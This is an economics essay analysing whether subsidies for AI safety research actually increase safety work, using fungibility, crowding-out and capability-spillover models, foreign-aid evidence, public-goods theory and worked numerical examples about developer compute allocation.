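# Do Subsidies for AI Safety Research Add Safety Research? Fungibility, Crowding Out and Capability Spillover

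## What a safety subsidy is meant to change

AI safety research aims to make artificial intelligence systems less likely to cause serious harm. One branch is alignment, which the UK AI Security Institute describes in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* as the search for ways to make AI systems do what people want without causing damage or escaping human control. Other branches are interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), robustness (keeping a system reliable under unusual or hostile inputs) and evaluation (testing a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour). Capability research makes AI systems able to do more, or to work better or more cheaply. Developers, the companies that train the most advanced or "frontier" models, do both kinds of research.

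Governments, philanthropists and companies also support safety research from outside, with money, computing power ("compute"), access to models or tax relief. Any such support is a safety subsidy. Most people who give one hope to shift the balance of research, meaning safety research's share of the resources used for safety and capability research combined. Paying for safety research does not guarantee more of it. If a funder spends £10 million on work that a developer would have paid for anyway, the developer can spend its own £10 million on something else. Economists use the word additionality for the safety research that would not have existed without the subsidy.

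### Why developers may fund too little

Suppose a method for catching deceptive behaviour in models costs £10 million to develop. It saves the developer £4 million in avoided accidents, and it saves rival developers and the public another £20 million. Society gains £14 million overall, but the developer that pays for the research loses £6 million, so it has a good commercial reason not to do the work.

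Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds that spillovers of this kind are considerable in the frontier AI industry, and adds that safety research has fixed, up-front costs. Developers are also in what Trout calls an existential race for market share, and a company that expects to go under if it falls behind will spend its research money where it improves the product soonest. They also share a reputation, so a severe AI accident at one company would hurt all of them, much as the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 hurt American nuclear power. Each developer therefore bears only part of the harm from its own carelessness, and cannot fully protect itself by being careful.

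The argument is much stronger for some risks than for others. Trout concludes that market forces already push companies to take care over small risks and over accidents that harm their own customers, and that the incentives are weakest for catastrophes that harm outsiders. A chatbot that invents facts loses sales, so its developer will pay to fix it. Outside money is therefore most likely to replace developers' own spending on the safety work they already have the most reason to do.

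Safety research requires compute as well as money. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) models a developer that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and paying customers. In the model, compute used for safety neither serves customers nor advances the frontier. Gan cites Anthropic, which describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and says that demand for it has historically exceeded capacity. Under those conditions, every safety experiment displaces work that would have earned money or helped develop the next model.

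### Forms of support and current programmes

The simplest subsidy is a grant that pays salaries and project costs. Donated compute lets researchers run experiments that a university budget would not cover. Companies can also give researchers model access, usually as credits for free use of their models or training tools. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), for example, Thinking Machines offered up to $50,000 in credits for its Tinker service to people doing safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Tax relief would go to developers instead, lowering their tax bills according to what they spend on safety. Trout lists proposals for it by the legal scholars Mirit Eyal and Yonathan Arbel and by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

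The Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute launched in July 2025, has awarded about £27 million to 60 projects chosen from more than 800 applications. Recipients include LawZero, the non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, and a team led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris. Individual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*. DIGIT reported that the launch offer included up to £5 million in cloud computing credits.

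Some philanthropic grants are larger than that. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, was granted $108 million in base funding by the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, plus $52 million that depends on its hiring and compute needs. In the largest of these programmes, the chipmaker NVIDIA will provide $50 million a year in computing resources for five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents (Times of Oman, *NVIDIA to invest USD 250 million in UK AI safety research*, 2026). Most of the compute is for the wider research community, and a portion is for Imperial College London and two new laboratories, BOLD and SOFAIR.

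Developers are also on this list as donors. OpenAI gave the Alignment Project $7.5 million, about £5.6 million of its total. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI argued that developers are best placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of compute, while independent teams are better placed to explore conceptual ideas that don't fit any company's plans. It also said that its money would not change the selection process and would let the fund support more projects that reviewers had already vetted. This is a plausible claim of additionality for the fund, but it doesn't establish what OpenAI would otherwise have done with the $7.5 million.

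### More research, a larger share, lower risk

Funders are not always clear about what they want. In its launch statement for the Alignment Project, the UK government spoke of helping safety keep pace with rapidly advancing capabilities, which is a goal about the amount of safety work relative to capabilities work. In the same statement, it presented alignment as a way to remove a barrier to AI adoption and keep Britain competitive. Most safety subsidies aim for some mixture of more safety research, a larger share of AI research devoted to safety, and a lower risk of serious harm. Any one of these can happen without the other two.

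In the reference case of Gan's model, a developer puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. These figures are assumptions, not measurements of any company. Under them, safety research uses about 9 percent of research compute (5 out of 55).

In the scenario, compute doubles every six months and the most advanced stage of development lasts 18 months. The amount of safety research grows eightfold over that stage, but its share of compute stays the same. This growth does not make the developer safer, because the pace of safety learning in Gan's model depends on the share of compute, not the amount. The scenario's probability of a catastrophic loss of control on this path is 75 percent, which is a judgment about risk rather than an estimate from data.

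Now suppose the developer moves 10 of its 50 points from capability research to customers. Safety research stays at 5 points, but its share of research rises from 9 to 11 percent. Risk could fall or rise. Slower progress gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability arrives. It also means more months spent at each level, and Gan assumes that a capable model in use carries some danger every month. If the second effect is larger, risk rises even though safety's share of research has grown.

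Risk can also fall without a change in the quantity or share of safety research. Developers might install safeguards that already exist. They might also do more of their safety work early and less of it late, keeping the same average share over the whole period. In Gan's model, this can lower the total danger because safety knowledge reduces every later hazard.

Public commitments often blur these distinctions. Gan recalls that OpenAI pledged in 2023 to spend 20 percent of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, on aligning superintelligence. This was a fixed amount of compute, although it was stated as a percentage. If the company's total compute had then grown eightfold, the pledge would have equaled 2.5 percent of the new total, even if OpenAI had spent it all at once. Bengio and colleagues instead called in 2024 for a minimum share, with at least a third of AI research budgets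 going to safety and ethical use, so the amount would grow with the budgets.

### Counting the gains and losses

A few quantities are enough to track what happens to a subsidy. The values in the last column are invented for illustration.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G | Size of the subsidy, in units of resources | 100 |
| d | Leaked share: the fraction that ends up in capability work instead of the intended safety work | 0.1 |
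| k | Crowding-out rate: the safety effort that others withdraw for each unit of safety work the subsidy pays for | 0.3 |
| v | The fraction of the withdrawn safety money that goes to capability work | 0.5 |
| e | Capability spillover: the gain in capability from each unit of net safety work | 0.2 |

Of the 100 units, 10 leak into capability work and 90 pay for safety research. In response, others cut their own safety effort by 0.3 × 90, or 27 units. The net gain in safety research is therefore 63 units. In symbols:

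Net safety gain = G(1 − d)(1 − k)

Capability work gains from three directions. It receives the 10 leaked units directly. It also receives half of the 27 units that others withdrew, which is 13.5; the other half goes to customers, shareholders or anything else. Finally, the 63 units of added safety research produce some capability as a by-product, worth 0.2 × 63, or 12.6 units. The total is 36.1:

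Net capability gain = Gd + vkG(1 − d) + e × (net safety gain)

The spillover applies only to the net figure because the safety work that others gave up would have had spillovers of its own.

The rate k includes cutbacks by anyone, including the recipient of the subsidy, rival developers and other donors. It is negative if the subsidy leads others to do more safety research, which economists call crowding in. When k and v both equal 1, the net safety gain is zero and the net capability gain is G, so the donor has in effect paid only for capability research.

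Leakage (d) and spillover (e) can be hard to tell apart from outside a project. One Alignment Project grant went to the physicists Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, who are studying a training method whose outcomes should be easier to predict and steer. They will also test whether a technical change can speed up training and improve performance. If the project produces real safety research and also improves performance, the performance gain counts as spillover. If it were ordinary performance research with a safety label, its whole cost would count as leakage. A funder who trusts the labels will miss mislabelled projects and set d too low.

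The first two terms of the capability formula are resources, while the third is a gain in capability, expressed as the amount of capability research that would have produced it. The balance of research counts only resources, so the comparison in the example is 63 units of safety to 23.5 of capability. The subsidy does well by that measure, but that standard is easy to meet. Gan's reference case has ten units of capability research for every unit of safety research, so a subsidy that added nine units of capability research for each unit of safety research would still raise the safety share.

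These formulas do not include risk. The example has 63 units of safety research and 36.1 units of capability gain, so it makes the world safer only if a unit of safety research removes more than about 0.57 times as much danger as a unit of capability gain adds. People who agree on every number in the table can disagree about that ratio, and so about whether the subsidy was worth giving.

### When the subsidy pays for AI labour

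Until recently, most safety grants paid for people. Resolution plans to spend its grant on researchers, but also on GPUs (the chips that run AI models) and tokens (the units in which companies meter model use), so that AI systems can do part of the reasoning. Resolution said in its launch post that it was investing heavily in automating alignment research.

Leakage into capability work is easier when AI agents do the research. A specialist in alignment theory has skills and convictions that tie her to the subject, and a rival project needs months to hire her away. An AI agent can switch from a safety problem to a capability problem the same day, on the same chips, if someone changes its instructions. The switch would also be hard for outsiders to spot. Gan notes that cloud providers can tell training a model from running one, but would find it harder to tell safety research from capability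 research. Resolution has ruled out large training runs, which are one obvious route into capability work, but it has not ruled out the smaller experiments and automated reasoning that both kinds of research use.

The crowding-out rate can also change. If outside agents take over a type of safety testing, a developer with a single pool of compute can reassign its own agents to capability research the same day, without retraining or dismissing anyone. Software that helps agents plan and check alignment experiments could also help them with other experiments, which would raise e.

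However, experienced safety researchers are scarce, so a large grant for salaries may mainly move them from one safety team to another. Resolution's founders came from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, which also works on alignment, so their move adds safety research only to the extent that they get more done at Resolution or their old employers replace them. Compute does not have to come from another safety team. A funder who can check what the agents are working on may therefore add more safety research by spending a million pounds on AI labour than on salaries, but a funder who cannot check may add less.

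## Fungibility: when earmarked support frees a developer's own money

A developer can spend all of a safety gift on safety research and still do hardly more safety research than before, if it cuts its own safety budget at the same time. Economists call support fungible when a recipient can offset it by moving its own resources to other uses. An auditor who checks the donor's receipts will find nothing wrong, because the developer moved its own money. This offset is the part of the previous section's crowding-out rate k that comes from the recipient itself.

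### When an earmark binds

Suppose a developer has 1,000 units of research resources and puts 6 percent into safety, so that 60 units go to safety research and 940 to capability research. A donor then adds 20 units that can only be used for safety research. If the developer still wants to put 6 percent of its new total of 1,020 units into safety, it will use 61.2 units there. The donation covers 20 of these, so the developer's own contribution falls from 60 units to 41.2. Safety research grows by 1.2 units and capability research by 18.8.

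The donor's condition made no difference here, since a cheque with no strings would have had the same result. An earmark binds only when it exceeds what the recipient would have spent on that purpose anyway, counting the gift as part of its budget. Write R for the developer's own research resources, G for the gift and p for the share that the developer wants to spend on safety. Then:

Safety research after the gift = the larger of p(R + G) and G

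With a gift of 100 units, the developer would like to spend 66 units on safety (6 percent of 1,100), but the condition requires 100. It withdraws all 60 of its own units, the most it can. Safety research rises by 40 units to 100, and capability research gains the 60 units the developer withdrew.

| Gift | Safety research | Capability research | Added safety research | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
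| 0 | 60 | 940 | – | 6% |
| 20 | 61.2 | 958.8 | 1.2 | 6% |
| 63.8 | 63.8 | 1,000 | 3.8 | 6% |
| 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 40 | 9.1% |
| 200 | 200 | 1,000 | 140 | 16.7% |

The earmark starts to bind when the gift reaches about 63.8 units. Below that point, each extra unit of the gift adds 0.06 units of safety research, and above it, each extra unit adds a full unit. Splitting the money among developers can therefore add much less safety research. Five gifts of 20 units, each to a different developer of this kind, add 6 units in total, while one gift of 100 to a single developer adds 40.

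The recipient's own plans matter as much as the size of the gift. If a developer does no safety research and wants none, it has no safety spending to withdraw, so a gift of 100 adds 100. If a developer puts 12 percent of its budget into safety, the same gift adds only 12, because the developer already planned to spend more than the donor requires. The more a developer already spends on safety, the more of its own money a gift can displace. A good safety record is therefore weak evidence that the next gift will add anything, though funding the least careful developer may not be better, since its safety research may be poor.

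The example assumes that the developer treats the gift like any other income and spends whatever it saves on capability research. It might instead use some of the savings to serve more customers or pay shareholders, in which case v, the fraction of withdrawn money that goes to capability work, is below 1. It might also be unable or unwilling to cut its own safety budget so precisely. How much real recipients cut is an empirical question.

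### What happened to foreign aid

Economists first studied fungibility in governments. In 1978, McGuire modelled how American local governments respond to federal education grants. Researchers later applied similar models to foreign aid, where donors feared that their money for schools and farms was indirectly paying for armies. In *Is Foreign Aid Fungible?*, Pack and Pack (1990) found that Indonesia spent its aid largely as the donors intended and did not collect less tax because of it. But in *Foreign Aid and the Question of Fungibility*, Pack and Pack (1993) reported that the Dominican Republic's government moved enough money between categories to thwart the donors' intentions.

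Feyzioglu, Swaroop and Zhu (1998), in *A Panel Data Analysis of the Fungibility of Foreign Aid*, studied fungibility across countries using annual data from 1971 to 1990. In their model, a government buys defence and education and receives aid for education. The aid moves the government's budget line outward, with a kink where education spending equals the aid, because the government cannot spend less on education than the donor gave. The table above describes the same line, with safety research in place of education and capability research in place of defence.

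They then allow for a government that can shift only part of its aid. A fraction φ works like general income, and the rest adds to spending on the donor's purpose, whatever the government would have preferred. The aid is fully fungible when φ is 1 and fully additional when φ is 0. To estimate φ, Feyzioglu and colleagues compared how much a sector's spending rises when the government receives another dollar of cheap loans for that sector with how much it rises when the government has another dollar from any other source.

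| Sector | Added spending per extra dollar of general budget | Added spending per extra dollar of loans for the sector | Estimated φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport and communication | $0.10 | $0.92 | 0.09 |
| Energy | $0.01 | $0.36 | 0.65 |
| Agriculture | $0.03 | −$0.05 | 1.08 |

Governments spent transport loans almost entirely on transport. They offset farm loans completely and energy loans in large part. The estimates for education and health were too imprecise to rule out any value of φ between 0 and 1, though a second method, using data on public investment, pointed to fungible education aid. The study tentatively suggests that transport differed because lenders often required governments to pay a large part of a project themselves, and because roads and ports are built in large units that are hard to trim. It found no sign that aid ended up in military budgets, which was the diversion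 donors most feared. Similarly, the money freed by AI safety funding may not all go to capability research.

A government can also respond to aid by cutting taxes, which takes money out of the public budget. In a sample of 38 countries, an extra dollar of aid raised total government spending by only 33 cents. In the sample of 14 countries used for the sector estimates, it raised spending by 95 cents. *What Does Aid to Africa Finance?* found that each dollar of aid to African countries led to 90 cents more government spending, with signs that aid was partly fungible between sectors.

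When money stays where a donor put it, economists call this the flypaper effect, because the money sticks where it hits. The term comes from research on grants to local governments. In the simplest theory, a town should treat a grant much like a rise in its residents' incomes and return most of it to them through lower taxes. Towns have tended to keep far more of it in the public budget than that theory predicts. The 90 and 95 cents in the aid studies fit the same pattern. The transport loans show an equivalent effect inside the budget, since a dollar for transport added about nine times as much to transport spending as a dollar of general revenue did.

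The flypaper effect seems to be stronger when the money never enters the recipient's accounts. Van de Sijpe's *Is foreign aid fungible?* separates aid that appears in a government's budget from aid that does not, using technical cooperation (advisers, training and similar help) as a proxy for off-budget aid. Technical cooperation made up most education and health aid, and it displaced little or none of the governments' own spending in either sector. The results for on-budget aid were too unstable to show how much of it governments offset. Hiring safety researchers directly is closer to technical cooperation than paying into a developer's research budget is.

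The intermediate values of φ can be put into the example. When the recipient can shift only a fraction φ of a gift, and the earmark does not bind on that fraction:

Added safety research = G(1 − φ + pφ)

If the developer treated the gift of 20 units as governments treated transport loans, it would add about 18.3 units of safety research. It would add 7.8 units under the energy estimate and 1.2 under full fungibility. These figures illustrate how much the result depends on φ and are not forecasts for AI. The sector estimates come from 128 observations of 14 governments and cover loans rather than grants. The large difference between 33 and 95 cents shows how much the choice of countries matters.

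Companies also differ from governments in ways that affect φ. A developer's managers can change their plans mid-month, while a ministry usually works to an annual budget that others have voted on. Support given as compute is the most likely to be fully offset, because chips are easier to reassign than specialists and the head of a safety team will resist losing staff.

### Compute in a single pool

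Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool". The phrase comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October 2026, a document that companies file with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. According to Gan, Anthropic divides this pool among research, model development, customers and internal use. Demand has historically exceeded capacity, so Anthropic would probably put any compute freed by a gift to another use at once.

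That use need not be capability research. Gan reports that, according to one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. If freed compute followed the same split, most of it would go to research and internal work. But a donor can't infer from an average split where the next unit would go, and a developer with a queue of paying customers might well use the freed compute to serve them first.

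The pool is also not perfectly fungible. By Gan's account, the filing warns that if Anthropic's needs change, it may be left with leased or dedicated infrastructure that suits them poorly. A donor could give chips that are unsuitable for training frontier models, but capability research would still gain unless the hardware they replace is also unsuitable or the safety team keeps its old machines as well. If the team moves its experiments to the donated cluster from machines that could train frontier models, the developer gets those machines back.

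As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of responsible AI development. Such a duty may raise the share a developer wants to spend on safety. It doesn't prevent offset, because a conscientious manager who thinks 6 percent is the right share will restore that share after a gift, and may sincerely consider the result balanced.

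The 6 percent in the example is close to a real figure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes figures on how the company allocated compute during one week, 13 to 20 July 2026. Safety research took about 6 percent of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development, as the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Safety's share was about 12 percent when counting only the research that AI led.

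Anthropic counted safety research conservatively. The 6 percent figure excludes projects that advance both capability and safety, as well as the compute used to run safety classifiers, the models that screen for dangerous uses. According to IT之家, the company also cautions that a share of compute is a poor measure of total effort, because safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model. A team of gifted researchers running small experiments could contribute a great deal while accounting for very little of the 6 percent.

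These exclusions affect any estimate of additionality. Suppose a donor reads that a developer spends 6 percent on safety and expects a gift of 100 units to add 40. Suppose also that the developer puts its own figure at 12 percent, because it counts projects that also improve capability, which make up half of its safety effort. If those projects satisfy the donor's condition, the gift adds only 12 units, because the developer can charge the donor for work it was already doing. A donor who wants to rely on a published share has to write that share's definition of safety research into the grant agreement.

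*Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". Total compute is easier to verify than its split between kinds of work. According to *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (Park, 2026), outsiders checking the split would need the category definitions as well as the numbers, and would have to rerun the classifier on a random sample of the work. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) calls for third-party audits, and *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes counting doubtful cases as capability work.

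Even with a perfectly audited week, a donor cannot know what the developer would have done without a gift. Aid donors have usually guessed this from the recipient's past budgets, and Feyzioglu and colleagues explain why that method fails when the recipient's own resources swing from year to year. The problem is much worse for a fast-growing developer. If compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, the developer with 1,000 units has 4,000 a year later, and if it devotes 6 percent of them to safety, it would put in 240 units without any help.

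If a donor gives 100 units in that second year on condition that the developer also keeps up last year's 60, the developer must do 160 units of safety research. It would have done more than that anyway, so it can meet the condition in full while the gift adds only 6 units. The same gift added 40 units in the first year, so it has lost most of its effect without anyone behaving differently. The condition on a fixed amount of compute promised over several years can therefore stop binding long before the compute runs out. A condition written as a share of the developer's compute would keep up with growth, provided that donor and developer agree on what counts toward the total.

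### Recipients with little to move

A nonprofit that does only safety research has no capability budget to shift money into. If a donor funds its interpretability work, it may spend more of its own money on evaluation. That matters to a donor who strongly prefers one over the other, but the money still goes to safety research. The nonprofit could, however, offset the gift over time by putting its own money into reserves or by putting less effort into fundraising, much as a government does when it cuts taxes after receiving aid. Other donors might also decide that the nonprofit no longer needs their money, in which case the gift would crowd out their donations.

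University laboratories are harder to judge because many of them do both kinds of research. Suppose a laboratory spends £1 million a year, £300,000 of it on safety. If the professor could move all of that £300,000 to other work, a new £200,000 safety grant might add very little safety research. But if earlier grants already restrict £250,000 of it to safety, the professor can move only the remaining £50,000, and the new grant must add at least £150,000. A donor can therefore learn more from how much unrestricted money a laboratory spends on safety than from its total budget.

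The professor might also move people instead of money. Two doctoral students who already work on safety can move onto the new grant, and the departmental funds that supported them can pay for two students who work on making models faster. The accounts would still show the grant supporting safety students, as the donor hoped. However, doctoral students have thesis topics and supervisors, so these changes mostly happen when someone new arrives, and a one-year grant may end before the laboratory has adjusted to it.

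Credits that a recipient cannot resell can still free its own money by replacing purchases it had already planned. Suppose a group receives the full $50,000 in credits from Thinking Machines. If it had planned to buy $30,000 of the company's training service, it can use the credits instead and keep its $30,000 for something else. The other $20,000 in credits can only pay for additional use, if the group finds any use for it. If the group had planned to buy nothing, the credits free no cash. To judge how much money the credits would free, a donor therefore needs to estimate what the group would have bought without them. This will often be little for a small academic group and at least the full value of the credits for a well-funded company.

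If a developer's safety team is short of staff rather than chips, the budget formula may overestimate how much safety research a subsidy adds. Suppose the team already uses 60 units of compute and has nobody free to run more experiments. A donor gives 100 units for safety, well above the point at which the earmark should bind. The team moves its existing experiments onto the donated chips, the developer takes back its own 60 units, and the remaining 40 donated units sit idle or are used for other work. Safety research stays the same, while capability research gains 60 units, plus any of the other 40 that are diverted to it.

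Anthropic's remark that safety research needs relatively little compute makes this case plausible, but AI agents are changing it. IT之家 reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means the AI can do most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervise, and none of the measured work ran entirely without people.

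Anthropic based the index on about 15,000 tasks from its July records. Claude investigated how the company carries them out, and a separate Claude model graded how automated they are. The index deserves some caution because the company's own model did the grading, though grading errors alone are unlikely to explain such a large jump in six months.

Where agents can do the work, compute substitutes for some of the missing staff. If the same team could supervise enough agents to use 90 units of compute well instead of 60, the gift of 100 would add 30 units of safety research instead of none. The developer could still withdraw its own 60 units. To get the full benefit of the agents, the donor would have to pay for enough supervisors to use all 160 units and get the developer to keep its 60 in safety research.

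## Crowding out: when developers do less safety work because others do more

A developer can cut its own safety work without receiving anything from a donor. Suppose a university team publishes a good method for catching deceptive behaviour in models. A developer that had planned to build such a method can adopt the published one and move its own researchers to other work. The donor who paid the university has no agreement with the developer and no right to see its accounts.

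Unlike fungibility, which works through budgets, this kind of crowding out works through research results, so it can affect developers that the donor has never dealt with. It can happen even when donors give only to nonprofits that do no capability research, because those nonprofits publish their findings and developers can then do less safety research themselves. Both fungibility and this kind of crowding out count toward the crowding-out rate k.

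### A developer that tops up other people's work

Suppose a developer values the total amount of safety research it can use, S, at 60 ln S, where ln is the natural logarithm, regardless of who produced it. Each unit the developer produces itself costs it 1. An extra unit is worth about 60/S, which is 2 when S is 30 and 0.5 when S is 120. The developer keeps producing research until S reaches 60, where an extra unit is worth what it costs.

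The developer wants 60 units of safety research in total, whoever produces them. It produces all 60 if nobody else does any, but only 40 if outsiders produce 20.

| Outside work | Developer's own work | Total | Added by the outside work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | – |
| 20 | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 40 |

Outside work adds to the total only when it exceeds 60 units, because the developer then has no safety work left to cut. Below that point, k equals 1.

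Outside work rarely replaces a developer's own work perfectly. A university team without access to frontier models has to study smaller ones, and a developer may need to redo much of the work before it can use the results. If each outside unit is a quarter as useful to the developer as one of its own, 20 outside units replace 5, and the developer's own work falls only to 55. The total is then 75 units, and k is 0.25.

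A low crowding-out rate is encouraging only if the outside work is good. The developer may discount the work because it is poor, in which case everyone should discount it, and the 75 units are worth no more than the original 60. But the developer may also discount good work on catastrophes that would mostly harm outsiders, because it gains little commercially from that work. The public gains a great deal from it, so the 15 additional units are then a real gain.

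Crowding out also has a different effect if developers keep their safety results to themselves. Suppose three developers each do 60 units of safety research in private, and a funder publishes 20 units that all three can use. Each developer then cuts its own work to 40 units. Together they cut 60 units in response to 20, so k equals 3, and total safety research falls from 180 units to 140. But each developer still has 60 units to draw on, because the three have only stopped doing the same 20 units of work separately. Any harm comes from how they use the 60 units of effort they have saved between them. If half of that goes to capability research, a safety subsidy of 20 units has led to 30 units of capability research.

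### The theory of privately provided public goods

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to keep anyone from using it. Published safety research comes close to meeting both conditions. Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution*, proved that when individuals pay for a public good voluntarily, moving income between them does not change the total they contribute, even if the money goes from people who give little of any extra income to people who give a lot.

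In the proof, each person cares about their own private consumption and about the total supply of the public good, S, and takes everyone else's contributions as given. A contributor stops giving when another pound for the public good is worth exactly as much to them as another pound of private spending. At given prices, this condition determines each contributor's private spending from S alone. Write it as x₁(S) for the first contributor, x₂(S) for the second and so on, and write W for everyone's income added together. Measured in money, the sum of all the budgets is then:

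W − S = x₁(S) + x₂(S) + … + xₙ(S)

Individual incomes do not appear in this equation, so S depends only on their total. If £10 moves from one contributor to another, the first gives £10 less, the second gives £10 more, and nobody's private spending changes.

Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, generalised the result and used it to study government spending. If a government taxes contributors and spends the revenue on the public good, each can cut their gift by the amount of the tax and be exactly as well off as before. Andreoni and Kanbur (2007), in *Twenty surprising years of BBV*, list this complete crowding out among the surprises that later became standard in graduate courses.

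How much public safety research crowds out a developer's own depends on who pays for it. Suppose the developer from the previous section, which has 1,000 units of resources and wants to put 6 percent into safety, applies that percentage to everything available to it, including safety research that others publish. If a government taxes it 20 units and spends them on public safety research, the developer has 980 units of its own and 20 units of free research. It still wants 60 units of safety research, so it does 40 itself, and the total is the same as it would have been without the programme.

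If taxpayers elsewhere fund the 20 units, the developer counts 1,020 units of resources and wants 61.2 units of safety research. The total rises by 1.2 units, as it did when a donor gave the developer an earmarked 20 units, because results the developer can fully use are worth as much to it as a donation. More generally, Ley (1996) uses diagrams in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* to show that contributors who would split extra income between the public good and private goods cut their own gifts by less than others add. The developer that values safety at 60 ln S is the limiting case, because its target does not depend on its wealth and it therefore cuts its own spending by as much as others add.

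Neutrality holds only if everyone who gains or loses money already contributes and nobody loses more than they had been giving. *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* (Faias, Moreno-García and Myles, 2020) reviews later work on what happens when these conditions fail. In the basic model, moving money from someone who gives nothing to someone who contributes raises the total given. Most of the taxpayers who support the Alignment Project were not paying for safety research before, so the neutrality theorem does not apply to them. OpenAI's $7.5 million gift to the same fund fits the theorem better, because OpenAI already did safety research and could have counted the gift toward that budget.

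Developers also differ in how much safety research they could cut. Suppose another developer values safety research at 40 ln S and can read everything the original developer publishes. It would want only 40 units in total, and 60 are already available, so it does none. Faias and colleagues report a related result by the economist James Andreoni: when there are very many potential contributors, only the richest gives anything. If AI developers behave this way, k depends mainly on how the one or two that do the most safety research respond, because the others have little or nothing to withdraw.

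*Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* shows that neutrality also fails when contributors take account of how their giving affects the relative prices of private goods. In AI safety, the main price to consider is researchers' pay. Suppose that 20 units of outside work push up salaries, so that the developer with the 60 ln S valuation pays 1.1 per unit instead of 1. The developer then does about 34.5 units itself, which brings total safety research to about 54.5 units instead of 60, so the subsidy has reduced the total by about 5.5 units.

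According to *Private Information in the BBV Model of Public Goods*, when contributors do not know one another's incomes, crowding out can be less than, equal to or more than one for one.

### When a developer values its own contribution

Andreoni (1990), in *Impure altruism and donations to public goods*, considered the pure theory's predictions extreme and implausible. People who give to charity care about more than the total raised. They may give out of guilt, sympathy or social pressure, or because giving makes them feel good, which Andreoni called a "warm glow". Donors do not get that feeling from a government grant, so they do not treat it as a full replacement for their own gifts, and crowding out is incomplete.

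A developer can gain from its own safety research in ways that it can't gain from other people's. An active safety team helps it recruit scientists who want to publish. Its researchers learn how its own models behave, and it can point to their work when regulators ask questions. Suppose the developer's benefit is 48 ln S from total research, S, plus 12 ln s from its own research, s, and each unit costs it 1. With no outside research, it produces 60 units. With 20 outside units, it produces about 45.3, and the total rises to 65.3. The crowding-out rate is about 0.74 instead of 1, although only a fifth of the developer's original motive came from the benefits specific to its own work.

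*An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis* (Andreoni, 1993) also found incomplete crowding out in a laboratory game with students, even though the public good was just a fund that paid out money. A developer that does safety research partly for its reputation may therefore be harder to crowd out than one that only wants to reduce accidents. But concern for its reputation may also lead it to choose projects that look impressive over projects that reduce risk.

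Contributors might also feel obliged to contribute when others do their share, as in a model by the economist Robert Sugden that Faias and colleagues describe. If developers felt this way, a public programme would lead them to do more safety work, provided they saw its funders as fellow contributors. They might instead see the government as taking over a job that used to be theirs.

### When outside work makes a developer's own more productive

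In these examples, outside research does the same job as the developer's own research, so the two are substitutes. They are complements when outside research makes the developer's own work more valuable. For instance, a better tool for examining the inside of a model lets a safety team learn more from each experiment.

Suppose 20 units of outside work produce tools that make each unit of the developer's own safety research 20 percent more productive. If the developer values safety results at 60 ln S, where S is the quantity of results, it still does 60 units of research but gets 72 units of results. Each unit of research achieves more, but the developer values additional results less, and with this formula the two effects cancel exactly.

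Now suppose the value of extra safety results falls more slowly as they accumulate. If the developer values them at 2√(60S), it again does 60 units of research without the tools, but it does 72 units with them and gets 86.4 units of results. The outside work has crowded in 12 units of research, so k is −0.6.

A developer that only has to pass a fixed safety test would do the opposite. If the test requires 60 units of results, better tools let the developer pass with 50 units of research instead of 60. The same free software can therefore lead one company to expand its safety team and another to shrink it. A funder that wants to crowd in safety research should look for developers that still have important safety problems to solve and for which better tools would make further work worthwhile.

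Fixed costs can also cause crowding in. Suppose a realistic environment for testing AI agents costs 20 units to build, and a developer would then need to spend 30 units on experiments whose results are worth 40 to it. The developer won't spend 50 to gain 40. If a funder builds the environment and publishes it, the developer will spend 30 to gain 40, so the funder's 20 units lead to 30 more in safety spending. But if the results were worth 60 to the developer, it would have built the environment itself, and the public version would only save it 20.

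### Model providers and their customers

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) applies the topping-up logic to an AI supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms use it in their businesses. Tsoy's example is travel agencies whose chatbot might give bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. An agency loses reputation or faces penalties when such accidents happen. Each agency can collect more data and do more safety training to make accidents rarer, but only for itself, whereas the provider can do the same for all the agencies.

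In the model, n data points from the provider are worth as much to an agency as n^ρ of its own. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's general data carry over to the agency's task. Each agency has a target level of safety training, at which one more data point would cost as much as it saves. The agency collects only the data it still needs to reach that target, and none if the provider's data are already enough.

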